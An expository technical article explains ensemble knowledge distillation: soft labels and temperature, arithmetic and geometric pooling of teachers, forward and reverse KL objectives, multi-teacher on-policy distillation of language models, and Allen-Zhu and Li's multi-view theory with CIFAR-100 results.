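# Distilling an Ensemble into One Student Model and What the Student Inherits

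## What it means to distil an ensemble into one model

Ensemble distillation is a machine-learning technique for replacing several trained models with one. An ensemble combines the outputs of separately trained models, its members, into a single prediction, most simply by averaging. The average is usually more accurate than any one member, but ten models need roughly ten times the computation of one for every question, which is rarely practical for a service with millions of users. Distillation avoids this by training one more model, the student, to imitate the combined output of the members, which together act as its teacher. Only the student then goes into service.

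But the members of an ensemble disagree, often on the hard cases, so it is not obvious what a trained student has inherited from them. To find out, we first need to define some terms.

### Probabilities, scores and soft labels

All the models discussed here output probabilities. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each of its categories, and these probabilities sum to one. A language model takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. After "The capital of France is", it should put most of its probability on "Paris". "Paris" is then added to the text, and the model predicts again. For the purposes of distillation, a language model is a classifier with a very large number of categories, applied repeatedly as the text grows.

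The probabilities come at the end of the computation. Before that, the network produces a raw score for each possible answer, which researchers call a logit and which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Distillation adds a setting to this step, the temperature T, which divides the scores first:

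p(k) = exp(z(k) / T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(k) is the score for answer k, and the sum runs over all answers. At T = 1 this is ordinary softmax. A higher T flattens the probabilities without changing their order.

*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this is useful. A photograph is labelled "cat". This is a hard label, which treats cat as right and every other category as wrong. A trained teacher gives each category a probability, and together these probabilities form a soft label. The last row below shows the same soft label at temperature 2, calculated by taking the square root of each probability and rescaling.

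| | cat | fox | dog | rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label, T = 1 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Soft label, T = 2 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

A student can learn from the soft label that a particular cat looks rather like a fox and hardly at all like a rabbit. When the teacher is very confident, this information is contained in tiny probabilities. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher assigns a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, while for another 2 it is the other way round. The difference reflects the shape of each digit, but probabilities that small have almost no effect on training unless a higher temperature makes them larger.

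### The training loss

To train a network is to adjust its weights so as to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. The standard distillation loss has two parts, one for the true labels and one for the teacher:

Loss = − α Σₖ y(k) log s₁(k) − (1 − α) T² Σₖ t(k) log s(k)

In this formula, y(k) is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, s₁(k) is the student's probability for answer k at temperature 1, and t(k) and s(k) are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the true labels count.

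The cat photograph shows what the teacher's part adds to the loss. Suppose one student reproduces the soft label exactly and another swaps fox and dog, giving 0.06 to fox and 0.20 to dog. Both give 0.72 to cat, so their hard-label loss is the same, about 0.33. The teacher's part (at T = 1) is 0.81 for the exact copy and 0.97 for the student with the swap, so only this part penalizes the swap.

The factor T² keeps the balance between the two parts of the loss roughly constant when the temperature T changes. It is needed because the gradient that soft labels produce on the student's scores shrinks roughly as 1/T². With the teacher held fixed, minimising the teacher's part is the same as minimising the forward KL divergence, which penalises the student for giving low probability to outputs that the teacher rates as likely. For a language model, Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy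 Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the teacher's part in the same form for each position in a text, summing over the whole vocabulary.

When the teacher is an ensemble, t comes from merging the members' probabilities, and there are two common ways to do this. The arithmetic pool is the ordinary average. The geometric pool multiplies the members' probabilities for each class, takes the nth root for n members, and rescales the results to sum to one. *Dark knowledge*, an undated set of slides by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, uses an example in which one model gives three classes probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 and another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The arithmetic pool is then 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, and the geometric pool is about 0.22, 0.50 and 0.28.

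The arithmetic and geometric pools can differ greatly when ensemble members disagree. Suppose one member gives an answer probability 0.5 and the other gives it 0.0001. The arithmetic pool gives it 0.25, while the geometric pool gives it under 0.01 before rescaling, so one member can nearly rule out an answer by giving it a very low probability. "The ensemble's average" can refer to either pool. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) averages probabilities, while *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana) averages logits, which is equivalent to geometric pooling.

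### Where the method comes from

Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil published the idea in 2006 in *Model Compression*. Their ensembles could contain thousands of simple models. A student needs many examples to imitate its teacher, and the available data has often already been used to train the teacher, so they generated synthetic inputs, labelled them with the ensemble and trained a small neural network on them. Ba and Caruana later recalled that the small networks had 1,000 times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate. They also noted that a student that mimicked its teacher perfectly would make exactly the same mistakes.

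The 2006 method matched logits directly. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, then at Google, introduced temperature and the name "distillation", and showed that their method becomes logit matching when the temperature is very high. One of their experiments shows how much information soft labels can carry. They trained a small network to imitate a larger one on handwritten digits, but removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After a single adjustment to the student's built-in bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the test 3s. It could only have learned about them from the small probabilities of "3" in the teacher's soft labels for other digits.

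The teacher in that experiment was one big network. The speech recognition experiment used a real ensemble, built from a slightly outdated version of the model behind Android's voice search. The model took in short frames of audio and assigned each to one of 14,000 labels for fragments of speech sounds. Ten copies, of about 85 million parameters each, were trained on some 2,000 hours of spoken English, with only their random starting weights differing. The ten were then distilled into one network the same size as each copy. Frame accuracy is the share of audio frames given the right label, and word error rate measures the mistakes in the final transcript.

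| System | Frame accuracy | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (one model) | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| Distilled single model | 60.8% | 10.7% |

The ensemble gained 2.2 points of frame accuracy over the baseline, and the student kept 1.9 of them. The student also kept the whole 0.2-point improvement in word error rate, but with a gain that small, rounding could hide a relatively large loss.

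People usually have this result in mind when they say that a student inherits the ensemble's knowledge, but it shows only that the student scored nearly as well as the ensemble. The table doesn't show whether the two made errors on the same frames. Stanton and colleagues therefore distinguish accuracy, which is how often the student is right, from fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match the teacher's. Even fidelity needs careful interpretation, because two models can agree often simply by both being accurate. A model that is right 95% of the time must agree with one that is right 75% of the time on at least 70% of cases, even if neither played any part in the other's training.

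### Same model ten times, or ten different models

In the speech experiment, the ten members were in effect the same model trained ten times. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, define this case as one where the members share their architecture, training algorithm and data, and differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the other chance elements of training. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 categories, such members have almost equal accuracy, with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points. Averaging the outputs of ten of them can still add about five points, because members with different seeds make somewhat different errors and averaging cancels much of that difference.

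In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Xiaomi and Peking University trained separate specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering from one starting model, then merged them into one student. The student answered each prompt, and the specialist for that prompt's subject scored every token of the answer. They used one specialist per prompt instead of averaging them all because the software specialist, for example, is probably worse on a mathematics prompt than the mathematics specialist, rather than equally good with different errors. This method, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), is now common in industry. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the large models whose developers have used it.

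Writers on distillation often treat these two situations as one. Fang and colleagues cover all multi-teacher distillation with a single formula, a weighted average of the teachers' probabilities whose weights can vary by input. Equal weights give the plain average, and giving one teacher all the weight gives Xiaomi's routing. Fang and colleagues also stress that teachers may not be equally reliable, but their formula doesn't represent why teachers disagree. Disagreement between seed-only members is mostly noise around a shared tendency, whereas a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist may disagree because only one of them knows the answer or because they have learned different ways of answering. If a student recovers most of a seed-only ensemble's gain, that is therefore weak evidence that it could hold two specialists' skills at once.

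Hinton and colleagues described both situations in a 2015 paper. Besides the speech ensemble, they trained 61 specialist models, each for a group of easily confused categories, to help a general image classifier at Google. The specialists raised its accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1% on a task with 15,000 categories. They had not yet shown that the specialists' knowledge could be distilled back into one network.

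The definition of an ensemble isn't perfectly sharp, because its members can differ in several ways. In *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models*, Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues built ensembles from thousands of models trained for the same task with different learning algorithms and settings. Ba and Caruana distilled nine speech networks that differed somewhat in their training sets and internal dimensions. Their ensemble had an 18.5% error rate in recognizing speech sounds. A wide single-layer student had a 20.0% error rate, compared with 23.6% for a network of about the same size trained on the true labels alone. Language model teachers can also be same-origin, meaning they descend from the same base model as the student, or cross-origin, meaning they descend from a different one.

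### What could pass to the student

The simplest possibility is that the student inherits the average of the ensemble members' predictions. If one member gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, a student that has learned their arithmetic mean gives it 0.5.

If two ensemble members confidently contradict each other, their average prediction can be 0.5, the same as if both were unsure and predicted 0.5. Averaging therefore removes the difference between the two cases before the student is trained. The part of an ensemble's uncertainty that comes from disagreement among its members is called knowledge uncertainty, and a student may or may not retain it. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) argues that the usual method, training a single small network to approximate the ensemble's average, does poorly because the uncertainty is hard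 to distil into that network.

A student could also end up with mostly one member's habits, such as its style or typical errors, or settle on a compromise that no member favoured. Song and Zheng illustrate these two outcomes with a constructed example in which the teacher's probability forms two separate humps and the student can form only one. Depending on the direction of the loss, the student either covers both humps and puts much of its probability in the gap between them, or covers only one. If one teacher writes two-line answers and another writes two pages, a student that had learned their average would write each length half of the time, whereas a student that had compromised would write half a page, which neither teacher would do.

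Three kinds of evidence bear on which of these happens. Theory can prove what a loss rewards, or what a network will learn in a simplified setting, such as the two-layer networks and specially structured data in Allen-Zhu and Li's proofs. Controlled experiments change one thing at a time, so they can identify causes. This is how Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, found that a teacher's influence spreads well beyond the prompts it scores. Production reports, such as Ma and colleagues' results for the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash, show that a method works at full scale, but they usually lack the comparison runs needed to tell which teacher or training step was responsible.

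## Theory: which combination of teachers the training loss asks for

When several teachers disagree, no student can match all of them, so training moves towards the student with the lowest total loss. A few lines of algebra show that this student is the arithmetic pool of the teachers under forward KL and the geometric pool under reverse KL, the two losses researchers use most. The two pools can differ even on which answer is most likely. The result changes if the student is too small to match its target, or if the teachers are combined over whole answers instead of single tokens.

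### The two directions of KL

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, so there are two versions. Writing t(k) for the teacher's probability for answer k and s(k) for the student's:

Forward KL = KL(t‖s) = Σₖ t(k) log( t(k) / s(k) )

Reverse KL = KL(s‖t) = Σₖ s(k) log( s(k) / t(k) )

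Forward KL weights each answer by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL weights it by the student's. Suppose a teacher gives three answers probabilities of (0.495, 0.495, 0.01). Student A nearly drops the second answer and gives (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), while student B gives each answer a third. With natural logarithms, forward KL is 1.59 for student A and 0.36 for student B, so it favours B. Reverse KL is 0.63 for A and 0.91 for B, so it favours A. This is why researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking.

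With one teacher and an unrestricted student, the choice makes no difference to where training ends, because both versions reach zero only when s equals t. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, add that when the student is already close to the teacher, the two versions also have nearly the same gradient. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, object that real students rarely have the capacity or the training time for this to matter. Their gradient formulas show what happens on the way. For the student's raw score for answer j, the gradients are:

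Forward: s(j) − t(j)

Reverse: s(j) × [ log( s(j) / t(j) ) − KL(s‖t) ]

The factor s(j) in the second formula makes the reverse KL gradient very small for any answer to which the student assigns almost no probability. If the teacher's probabilities are (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and the student's are (0.8999, 0.0001, 0.10), the gradient on the second answer is about −0.45 under forward KL and about −0.0009 under reverse KL, roughly 500 times smaller. The student would eventually recover the answer under either loss, but under reverse KL training could end before it does.

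### Forward KL to several teachers

Now take several teachers t₁, t₂ and so on, with weights wᵢ that sum to one, and train the student on the weighted sum of its forward KLs to each. Let m be the teachers' arithmetic pool, m(k) = Σᵢ wᵢ tᵢ(k). The trick is to insert m into the logarithm:

log( tᵢ(k) / s(k) ) = log( tᵢ(k) / m(k) ) + log( m(k) / s(k) )

Multiply both sides by wᵢ tᵢ(k) and sum over teachers and answers. In the last term the weighted teacher probabilities add up to m(k), which leaves the forward KL from the pool to the student:

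Σᵢ wᵢ KL(tᵢ‖s) = KL(m‖s) + Σᵢ wᵢ KL(tᵢ‖m)

The second term on the right doesn't contain s, so training cannot change it. The loss is lowest when the student equals the arithmetic pool. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) proves this in a study of how to make a model give the same answer when a question is reworded. The "teachers" in that study are one model's answers to each wording.

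The constant term is the average distance of the teachers from their pool. It equals the entropy of the pool minus the average entropy of the teachers, where entropy, H(t) = −Σₖ t(k) log t(k), measures how spread out a distribution is. This difference is a standard measure of knowledge uncertainty. Training the student on each teacher separately, without averaging them first, does not preserve the teachers' disagreement, because that disagreement ends up in the constant term, which has no effect on the student.

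*Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation* (2026) proves the weaker statement that the loss against the pool is never larger than the sum of the separate losses. It concludes that training on the pool is "strictly easier" because it avoids conflicting pressures, but this doesn't follow. The two losses differ by a constant, so their gradients are identical and the conflicting pressures already cancel in the sum.

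### Reverse KL to several teachers

For reverse KL, start by expanding the weighted sum:

Σᵢ wᵢ KL(s‖tᵢ) = Σₖ s(k) log s(k) − Σₖ s(k) Σᵢ wᵢ log tᵢ(k)

A weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a weighted product, so the inner sum is log Πᵢ tᵢ(k)^wᵢ. These products don't sum to one over the answers. Call their total Z, and divide by it to get the geometric pool g(k) = Πᵢ tᵢ(k)^wᵢ / Z. Substituting Z g(k) for the product gives:

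Σᵢ wᵢ KL(s‖tᵢ) = KL(s‖g) − log Z

Again the last term doesn't involve the student, so the loss is lowest when the student equals the geometric pool. Z is 1 when the teachers agree completely and smaller otherwise, so −log Z is a second measure of disagreement that doesn't affect training.

*Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to train on several specialists at once. The student writes an answer, every specialist scores each token of it, and the program merges the scores into a single geometric target with weights that can change from token to token. Xiaomi's routing gives one specialist all the weight on a given prompt, so the target is just that specialist's distribution.

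Equal weights can dilute what a specialist learned. Suppose three specialists come from the same base model and, on a mathematics prompt, only the mathematics specialist has changed from that base. The equal-weight geometric pool is the base's probability to the power 2/3 times the specialist's to the power 1/3, rescaled, so on a log scale the target keeps only a third of what the specialist learned. Real specialists don't differ from their base this neatly, but the result of Sun and colleagues is consistent with the example. With equal weights, their student closed 54% of the gap between its starting score and the specialists' scores, compared with 91.5% when the weights favoured the relevant specialist.

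### An example where the compromise wins

Suppose teacher A assigns three tokens the probabilities (0.899, 0.001, 0.100) and teacher B assigns them (0.001, 0.899, 0.100). Each teacher strongly favors a different token, and both give the third a low probability.

The arithmetic pool is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). For the geometric pool, the square roots of the products of the teachers' probabilities are about 0.030, 0.030 and 0.100, and dividing by their sum, 0.160, gives about (0.19, 0.19, 0.63). The geometric pool makes the third token the most likely by a wide margin, even though neither teacher preferred it, because one teacher nearly ruled out each of the other two.

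The table compares three possible students on three losses. The first two columns are the weighted sums derived above, with equal weights. The third column is the reverse KL to the teachers' arithmetic pool, m. It is easy to confuse with the second column but is a different quantity.

| Student | Mean forward KL to A and B | Mean reverse KL to A and B | Reverse KL to the arithmetic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
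| Copy of teacher A | 3.05 | 3.05 | 0.62 |
| Arithmetic pool | 0.62 | 2.44 | 0 |
| Geometric pool | 1.22 | 1.83 | 0.82 |

Reverse KL is mode-seeking, but it favors copying one teacher only in the third column, where the teachers are averaged before the loss is computed. There a copy of A has a lower loss than the compromise, and that loss can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, because the pool always contains half of A. In the second column, where the loss adds up a separate reverse KL for each teacher, copying A is the worst of the three options, since the student then puts 0.899 on a token to which B gives a probability of 0.001. So whether a student compromises or copies one teacher can depend on whether the teachers are averaged before or after the loss is computed. Averaging the teachers' raw scores, as Ba and Caruana did, produces the geometric target in either direction of KL.

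*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) describes the two pools in terms of voting. The arithmetic pool is a random dictatorship, equivalent to drawing one teacher at random and following it. The geometric pool gives every teacher a veto. The paper uses "forward" and "reverse" in the opposite sense from most of the distillation literature. It also examines when a pool of agents benefits every member, which is a separate question from what a student learns.

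A veto can help or hurt, depending on which teacher has it. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, consider one confident expert among uninformed teachers. Suppose there are ten possible answers, the expert gives the right one a probability of 0.991 and each of the others 0.001, and two uninformed teachers give every answer 0.1. The arithmetic pool gives the right answer 0.40 and the geometric pool gives it 0.53, because the expert's very low probabilities for the nine wrong answers have a large effect on a log scale and the uninformed teachers rule nothing out. If the uninformed pair is replaced by one misleading teacher that gives the right answer a one-in-a-million chance and splits the rest evenly, the arithmetic pool still gives the right answer about 0.50, but the geometric pool gives it about 0.01. Di and colleagues prove both tendencies in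 general and suggest that they help explain why reverse-KL training sometimes preserves a model's skills well and sometimes fails badly. Their framework can also count the student's own starting point as a teacher, so a run with one external teacher and a penalty for drifting too far from the start is already a two-teacher problem.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, deliberately chose a geometric target. They combine a model's ordinary predictions with those it makes when shown the correct solution, so that a token scores highly only if both support it. They also argue that an arithmetic mixture of two distributions with different peaks is too diffuse, and that the geometric one is sharper. The first argument is sound, but the second doesn't hold in general. For teachers A and B above, the arithmetic pool has an entropy of 0.95 and the geometric pool 0.92, so the geometric pool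 is hardly any sharper, and its peak is where neither teacher has one. In *DemoPSD* both sets of predictions come from the same model and one has at most 15% of the weight, so such clashes should be rare.

### When the student cannot match its target

Everything so far assumes that the student can reproduce the pool exactly. To see what happens when it can't, suppose the student is a single bell curve and the target has two peaks, like the one in Song and Zheng's example. The target here is an equal mixture of two bell curves, each with standard deviation 1, centred at −3 and 3.

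Under forward KL, the best single curve has the same mean and variance as the target, so it is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 3.16. It puts about 25% of its probability between −1 and 1, where the target has about 2%. Forward KL produces this compromise, which matches no teacher, however far apart the humps are.

Under reverse KL, whether it is better to match one hump or centre the curve between the two depends on the gap between them. The table gives the reverse KL of a curve that matches one hump and of the best centred curve.

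| Humps centred at | Student on one hump | Student centred between them |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 and 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| −3 and 3 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

When the gap between the target's two humps is deep, the student settles on one of them. The loss doesn't determine which, so it depends on the student's starting point. When the gap is shallow, the student spreads over both. This follows from writing reverse KL as −Σₖ s(k) log t(k) − H(s). The first term pulls the student towards outcomes that are likely under the target, and the second, the negative of the student's entropy, pushes it to spread out. When the target has no very unlikely region to avoid, the push to spread out is stronger. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) likewise describes reverse KL as two competing forces.

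As Zucchet and Linderman point out, though, the bell curve is a poor model of a language model. A language model can easily give two tokens a probability of 0.45 each. It is limited because it uses the same weights for every text, so fitting one context well can worsen the fit to another. They therefore study the simplest network with this problem, a single weight matrix that turns a random vector for each context into probabilities over 64 tokens. With few contexts, the student matches its teacher under either loss. With many, it can't, and for forward KL they prove exactly what happens to its entropy.

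The proof is short. At the optimum, multiplying all of the final layer's weights by a number slightly above or below 1 must leave the loss unchanged to first order. This forces the student's average raw score to be the same whether one averages with the teacher's probabilities or with the student's own. Since log s(k) is the raw score minus a constant, the student's cross-entropy against the teacher, −Σₖ t(k) log s(k), must equal the student's own entropy. Subtract the teacher's entropy from both sides, averaging over contexts:

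H(student) = H(teacher) + KL(teacher‖student)

So whatever the student fails to match shows up as extra entropy in its output. If the teacher is an arithmetic pool, the forward decomposition gives the pool's entropy as the members' average entropy plus their disagreement. The student's entropy is therefore that sum plus the student's own failure to fit. These three sources of uncertainty can't be told apart in the single distribution the student outputs. The result requires only a softmax output layer and converged training, so it applies to ordinary language models as well as the toy example.

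Reverse KL has no equally simple formula. In simulations of the toy model, a student trained with it was usually less spread out than its teacher, but it became more spread out once there were too many contexts to fit or the teacher's predictions were too diffuse.

### Whole answers and single tokens

A language model's answer is a series of tokens, so "the average of the teachers" can mean two different targets, an average over whole answers or an average at each token.

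Suppose teacher A always writes "yes yes" and teacher B always writes "no no". Averaging the teachers over whole answers gives each answer probability one half. A student trained with forward KL on answers from both teachers learns this average, even though it writes one token at a time. After a first "yes" it writes "yes" again, because every answer in its training data that starts with "yes" continues that way.

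Suppose instead that the student learns the average of the teachers' probabilities at each token, and that for the second token A puts all its probability on "yes" and B puts all its probability on "no", whatever the first token was. Each token the student writes is then equally likely to be "yes" or "no", regardless of what came before. The four possible answers each have probability one quarter, so half the time the student writes "yes no" or "no yes", which neither teacher would write.

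Di and colleagues give the general rule for the whole-answer average. At each point in the text the student's next-token probabilities are still a weighted average of the teachers', but the weights change:

weight of teacher i ∝ wᵢ × (probability that teacher i would have written the text so far)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. The weight is the probability that teacher i is the author, given the text so far. In a less extreme example, A writes "yes" with probability 0.8 at every position and B with probability 0.2.

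| Text so far | Weight on A | Next "yes", whole-answer average | Next "yes", token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| yes | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| yes yes | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| yes yes yes | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

After three tokens the student follows A almost entirely. Much smaller differences are enough in longer texts. If A gives each token a probability 10% higher than B does, the odds in favor of A are about 14,000 to 1 after 100 tokens. Such a student reproduces the mixture of teachers across many answers, but follows a single teacher within any one long answer.

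The average a student learns depends on who writes the training text and who scores it. If each teacher writes its own answers and the student learns each answer only from the teacher that wrote it, the student learns the whole-answer average. If all the teachers score the same text with fixed weights, it learns the token average. A student trained on the token average may switch between teachers' answers partway through, and this risk is greatest when the teachers ignore the preceding text. The "yes" and "no" example is a worst case, since a real teacher that reads "yes" may well continue with "yes".

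Reverse KL has the same two versions. In the whole-answer version, which leads to a geometric pool over whole answers, the probability of a first token depends both on the probability the teachers give it and on how much they agree about everything that could follow. Suppose both teachers give the correct first token 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. They agree perfectly about what follows the wrong token, but after the correct one they word the rest differently, so their geometric overlap (the Z of the earlier formula) is 0.9 at each further token. With 50 more tokens to write, the correct token's weight before normalization is 0.9 × 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.005, against 0.1 for the wrong one. The pool therefore starts with the correct token only about 4% of the time, although both teachers give it 0.9. Di and colleagues suggest that this dependence on the continuation may be one reason why on-policy distillation,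 in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, becomes fragile on long answers.

The explanation fits some methods better than others. Training can reach the whole-answer target only if it accounts for how changing an early token changes the text the student writes next. Zucchet and Linderman note that nearly all implementations ignore this effect because including it makes the gradient very noisy. *Janus-MOPD* (2026), a study of training with several teachers, also treats the sampled text as fixed while computing each update. The loss then becomes a separate reverse KL at each token, and the best unrestricted student is the geometric pool of the teachers' next-token probabilities, computed without looking ahead to later tokens. This student avoids the wrong-first-token problem, but it can still produce the third-token compromise wherever its teachers conflict.

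### The same loss as Bayesian inference

*Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation via Teacher-Informed Mixture Priors* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the ordinary multi-teacher loss in another way, using Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown, and updates it with data to get a posterior. Here the unknown is the student's full set of weights, and the data are the true labels. Each teacher supplies a prior that favours weights whose outputs resemble that teacher's.

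Fang, Chen and colleagues prove that minimizing the usual loss, the true-label loss plus a weighted sum of one cross-entropy per teacher, is equivalent to computing a separate posterior over the student's weights for each teacher, combining these posteriors by geometric pooling, and choosing the most probable weights. This is consistent with the result that forward KL leads to the arithmetic pool, because the geometric pool combines distributions over the student's weights, while the arithmetic pool averages the teachers' output probabilities. The logarithm of the pooled posterior contains Σᵢ wᵢ Σₖ tᵢ(k) log s(k), and collecting the terms for each answer k gives the arithmetic average of the teachers.

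In the Bayesian version, an alternative to geometric pooling is to combine the teachers' priors as a mixture, as Fang, Chen and colleagues do. This assumes that the student should resemble one of the teachers on each example, and the data help determine which. In their illustration, one prior is centred at 2, the other at 6, and the data average 3.5. The mixture gives a posterior with two peaks, and the higher peak comes from the prior that fits the data better. Geometric pooling merges the two priors into one centred at 4, which puts the estimate between 3.5 and 4. It also keeps the teachers' weights fixed, even if one teacher predicts the labels badly.

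They tested this on simulated two-class data with two teachers, each trained mostly on a different region. The teachers were right 66% and 67% of the time overall. A student trained on the ordinary weighted loss reached 72%, and one trained with the mixture prior reached 83%. The data had only two input variables, so the test was much simpler than training a language model. Making full use of a posterior with two peaks also requires many sampled settings of the student's weights, which together form an ensemble, and distillation was meant to replace the ensemble with a single model. Fang, Chen and colleagues draw such samples to estimate uncertainty.

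## Theory: why one network can match many

The training loss sets a target for the student but doesn't explain why a single network can get close to it. Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate this puzzle with ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network. They trained ten copies on CIFAR-100 from different random seeds. Each copy classifies practically all of its training images correctly and gets about 72% of new images right, while the average of their outputs gets about 77%. An eleventh ResNet-34, trained on the same images to imitate that average, gets about 74%.

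The eleventh network is the same size as the others and was trained on the same images, so a ResNet-34 can evidently learn more than ordinary training teaches it. Yet ordinary training seems to work, since the network ends up reproducing the correct answers. The soft labels must therefore give the student something that the correct answers don't, but it isn't obvious what that is.

The ensemble's advantage doesn't come from its size. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained the sum of ten ResNet-34s directly as one large network, it scored 68.88%, worse than a single ResNet-34. The advantage doesn't come from making up for a few failed members either, because the ten individually trained networks score almost the same.

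### Four features and two classes

Their explanation starts from a thought experiment with two classes, say cars and cats. Each class has two features, wheels and headlights for cars and eyes and ears for cats, and either feature is enough to recognize the class. In 80% of images, which Allen-Zhu and Li call multi-view, both features of the right class appear at full strength. The other 20% are single-view and show only one of the two, such as a car photographed head-on with its wheels hidden. Every image also contains one feature of the other class at a tenth of full strength, as when a headlight looks a little like a cat's eye.

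Early in training, a network learns one feature for each class, such as wheels for cars and ears for cats. Its random starting weights determine which feature it learns. These features are enough to classify 90% of the images, namely all the multi-view ones and half of the single-view ones.

The network then learns almost nothing more from those images, because the gradient is close to zero once it is confidently right. The remaining 10% of images, such as the head-on cars, still produce a gradient, but there are too few of them for the network to learn about headlights. It instead memorizes the incidental noise in each picture, which doesn't help with new pictures. The network finishes with 100% accuracy on its training images and 90% on new ones.

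A network with a different seed may learn headlights instead of wheels. If the odds are even, the chance that ten networks all miss headlights is 1 in 1,024. When the ensemble sees a new head-on car, the members that learned only wheels detect almost no familiar features and give both classes low scores, so the members that learned headlights determine the result. Allen-Zhu and Li average raw scores, which amounts to geometric pooling, and geometric pooling does well when an expert is combined with uninformed teachers.

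Suppose a picture of a car shows wheels, headlights and a faint trace of cat's eyes. The ensemble detects all four features, and its raw scores for car and cat are in the ratio 2 to 0.1. A single network that recognizes cats only by their ears would score the same picture 2 to 0. If we treat these numbers as raw scores at temperature 1, the ensemble gives "cat" a probability of 13.0% and the single network gives it 11.9%. Both classify the picture correctly, so the hard label barely penalizes the single network for missing the eyes. The soft label penalizes it on every picture with such a trace, and the network can match the soft labels across many pictures by learning to detect cats' eyes.

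The student therefore learns part of what cats look like from pictures of cars. This explanation fits well with a result from Hinton and colleagues, whose student recognized handwritten 3s even though it saw none in training.

### What the theorem proves

The formal version has many classes, each with two features, and a share μ of the images are single-view. In this setting, the error rates below hold with high probability. For a sense of scale, the last column applies them to the thought experiment, where μ is 20%.

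| Model | Error on new images | With μ = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One network trained on hard labels | 0.49μ to 0.51μ | about 10% |
| Ensemble | at most 0.01μ | at most 0.2% |
| Student of the ensemble | at most 0.01μ | at most 0.2% |
| Self-distilled student | at most 0.26μ | about 5% |

The single network's error is half of μ because it learns only one of the two features in nearly every class, so it misclassifies the half of the single-view images that show only the other. In the detailed statement of the theorem, the error bound for the ensemble and its student is even lower, at 0.001μ.

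Self-distillation means training a network to imitate one earlier network with the same architecture. It is surprising that this helps, because the teacher has learned no more than the student could have learned alone. In the theorem, it helps because the two networks start from different seeds, so in half of the classes they miss different features and the student ends up with both. In the other half they miss the same feature, and the student still lacks it after distillation. Overall, distillation cuts the error from about μ/2 to about μ/4. Allen-Zhu and Li describe self-distillation as an implicit ensemble of two.

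The proof needs strong assumptions. The network has only two layers and is convolutional, so it applies the same detectors to every patch of the image. The features are orthogonal, so detecting one gives no information about another, although the argument extends to features that overlap slightly. There is no label noise, the number of classes is large, and single-view images are rare enough for the network to memorize them. For self-distillation, the two features of each class must also be about equally strong. The theorem shows that this mechanism can occur when gradient descent trains a small but real network. Experiments are needed to show whether it also occurs in a network with dozens of layers trained on ordinary photographs.

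### Tests on real networks

Allen-Zhu and Li compared six image networks on CIFAR-100. In the table, the first number in each network's name is its number of layers, and the second, if any, is how many times wider than usual the layers are. The last column shows how much of the ensemble's gain over one network its student recovered, as a share of that gain.

| Network | One network | Ensemble of ten | Student of the ensemble | Self-distilled student | Share recovered |
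|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 73.74% | 73.14% | 40% |
| ResNet-34-2 | 77.01% | 81.48% | 79.23% | 79.07% | 50% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 79.03% | 78.12% | 56% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 84.69% | 83.81% | 83.56% | 72% |
| ResNet-22-10 | 81.17% | 84.33% | 83.71% | 83.26% | 80% |
| ResNet-16-10 | 80.03% | 83.18% | 82.67% | 82.25% | 84% |

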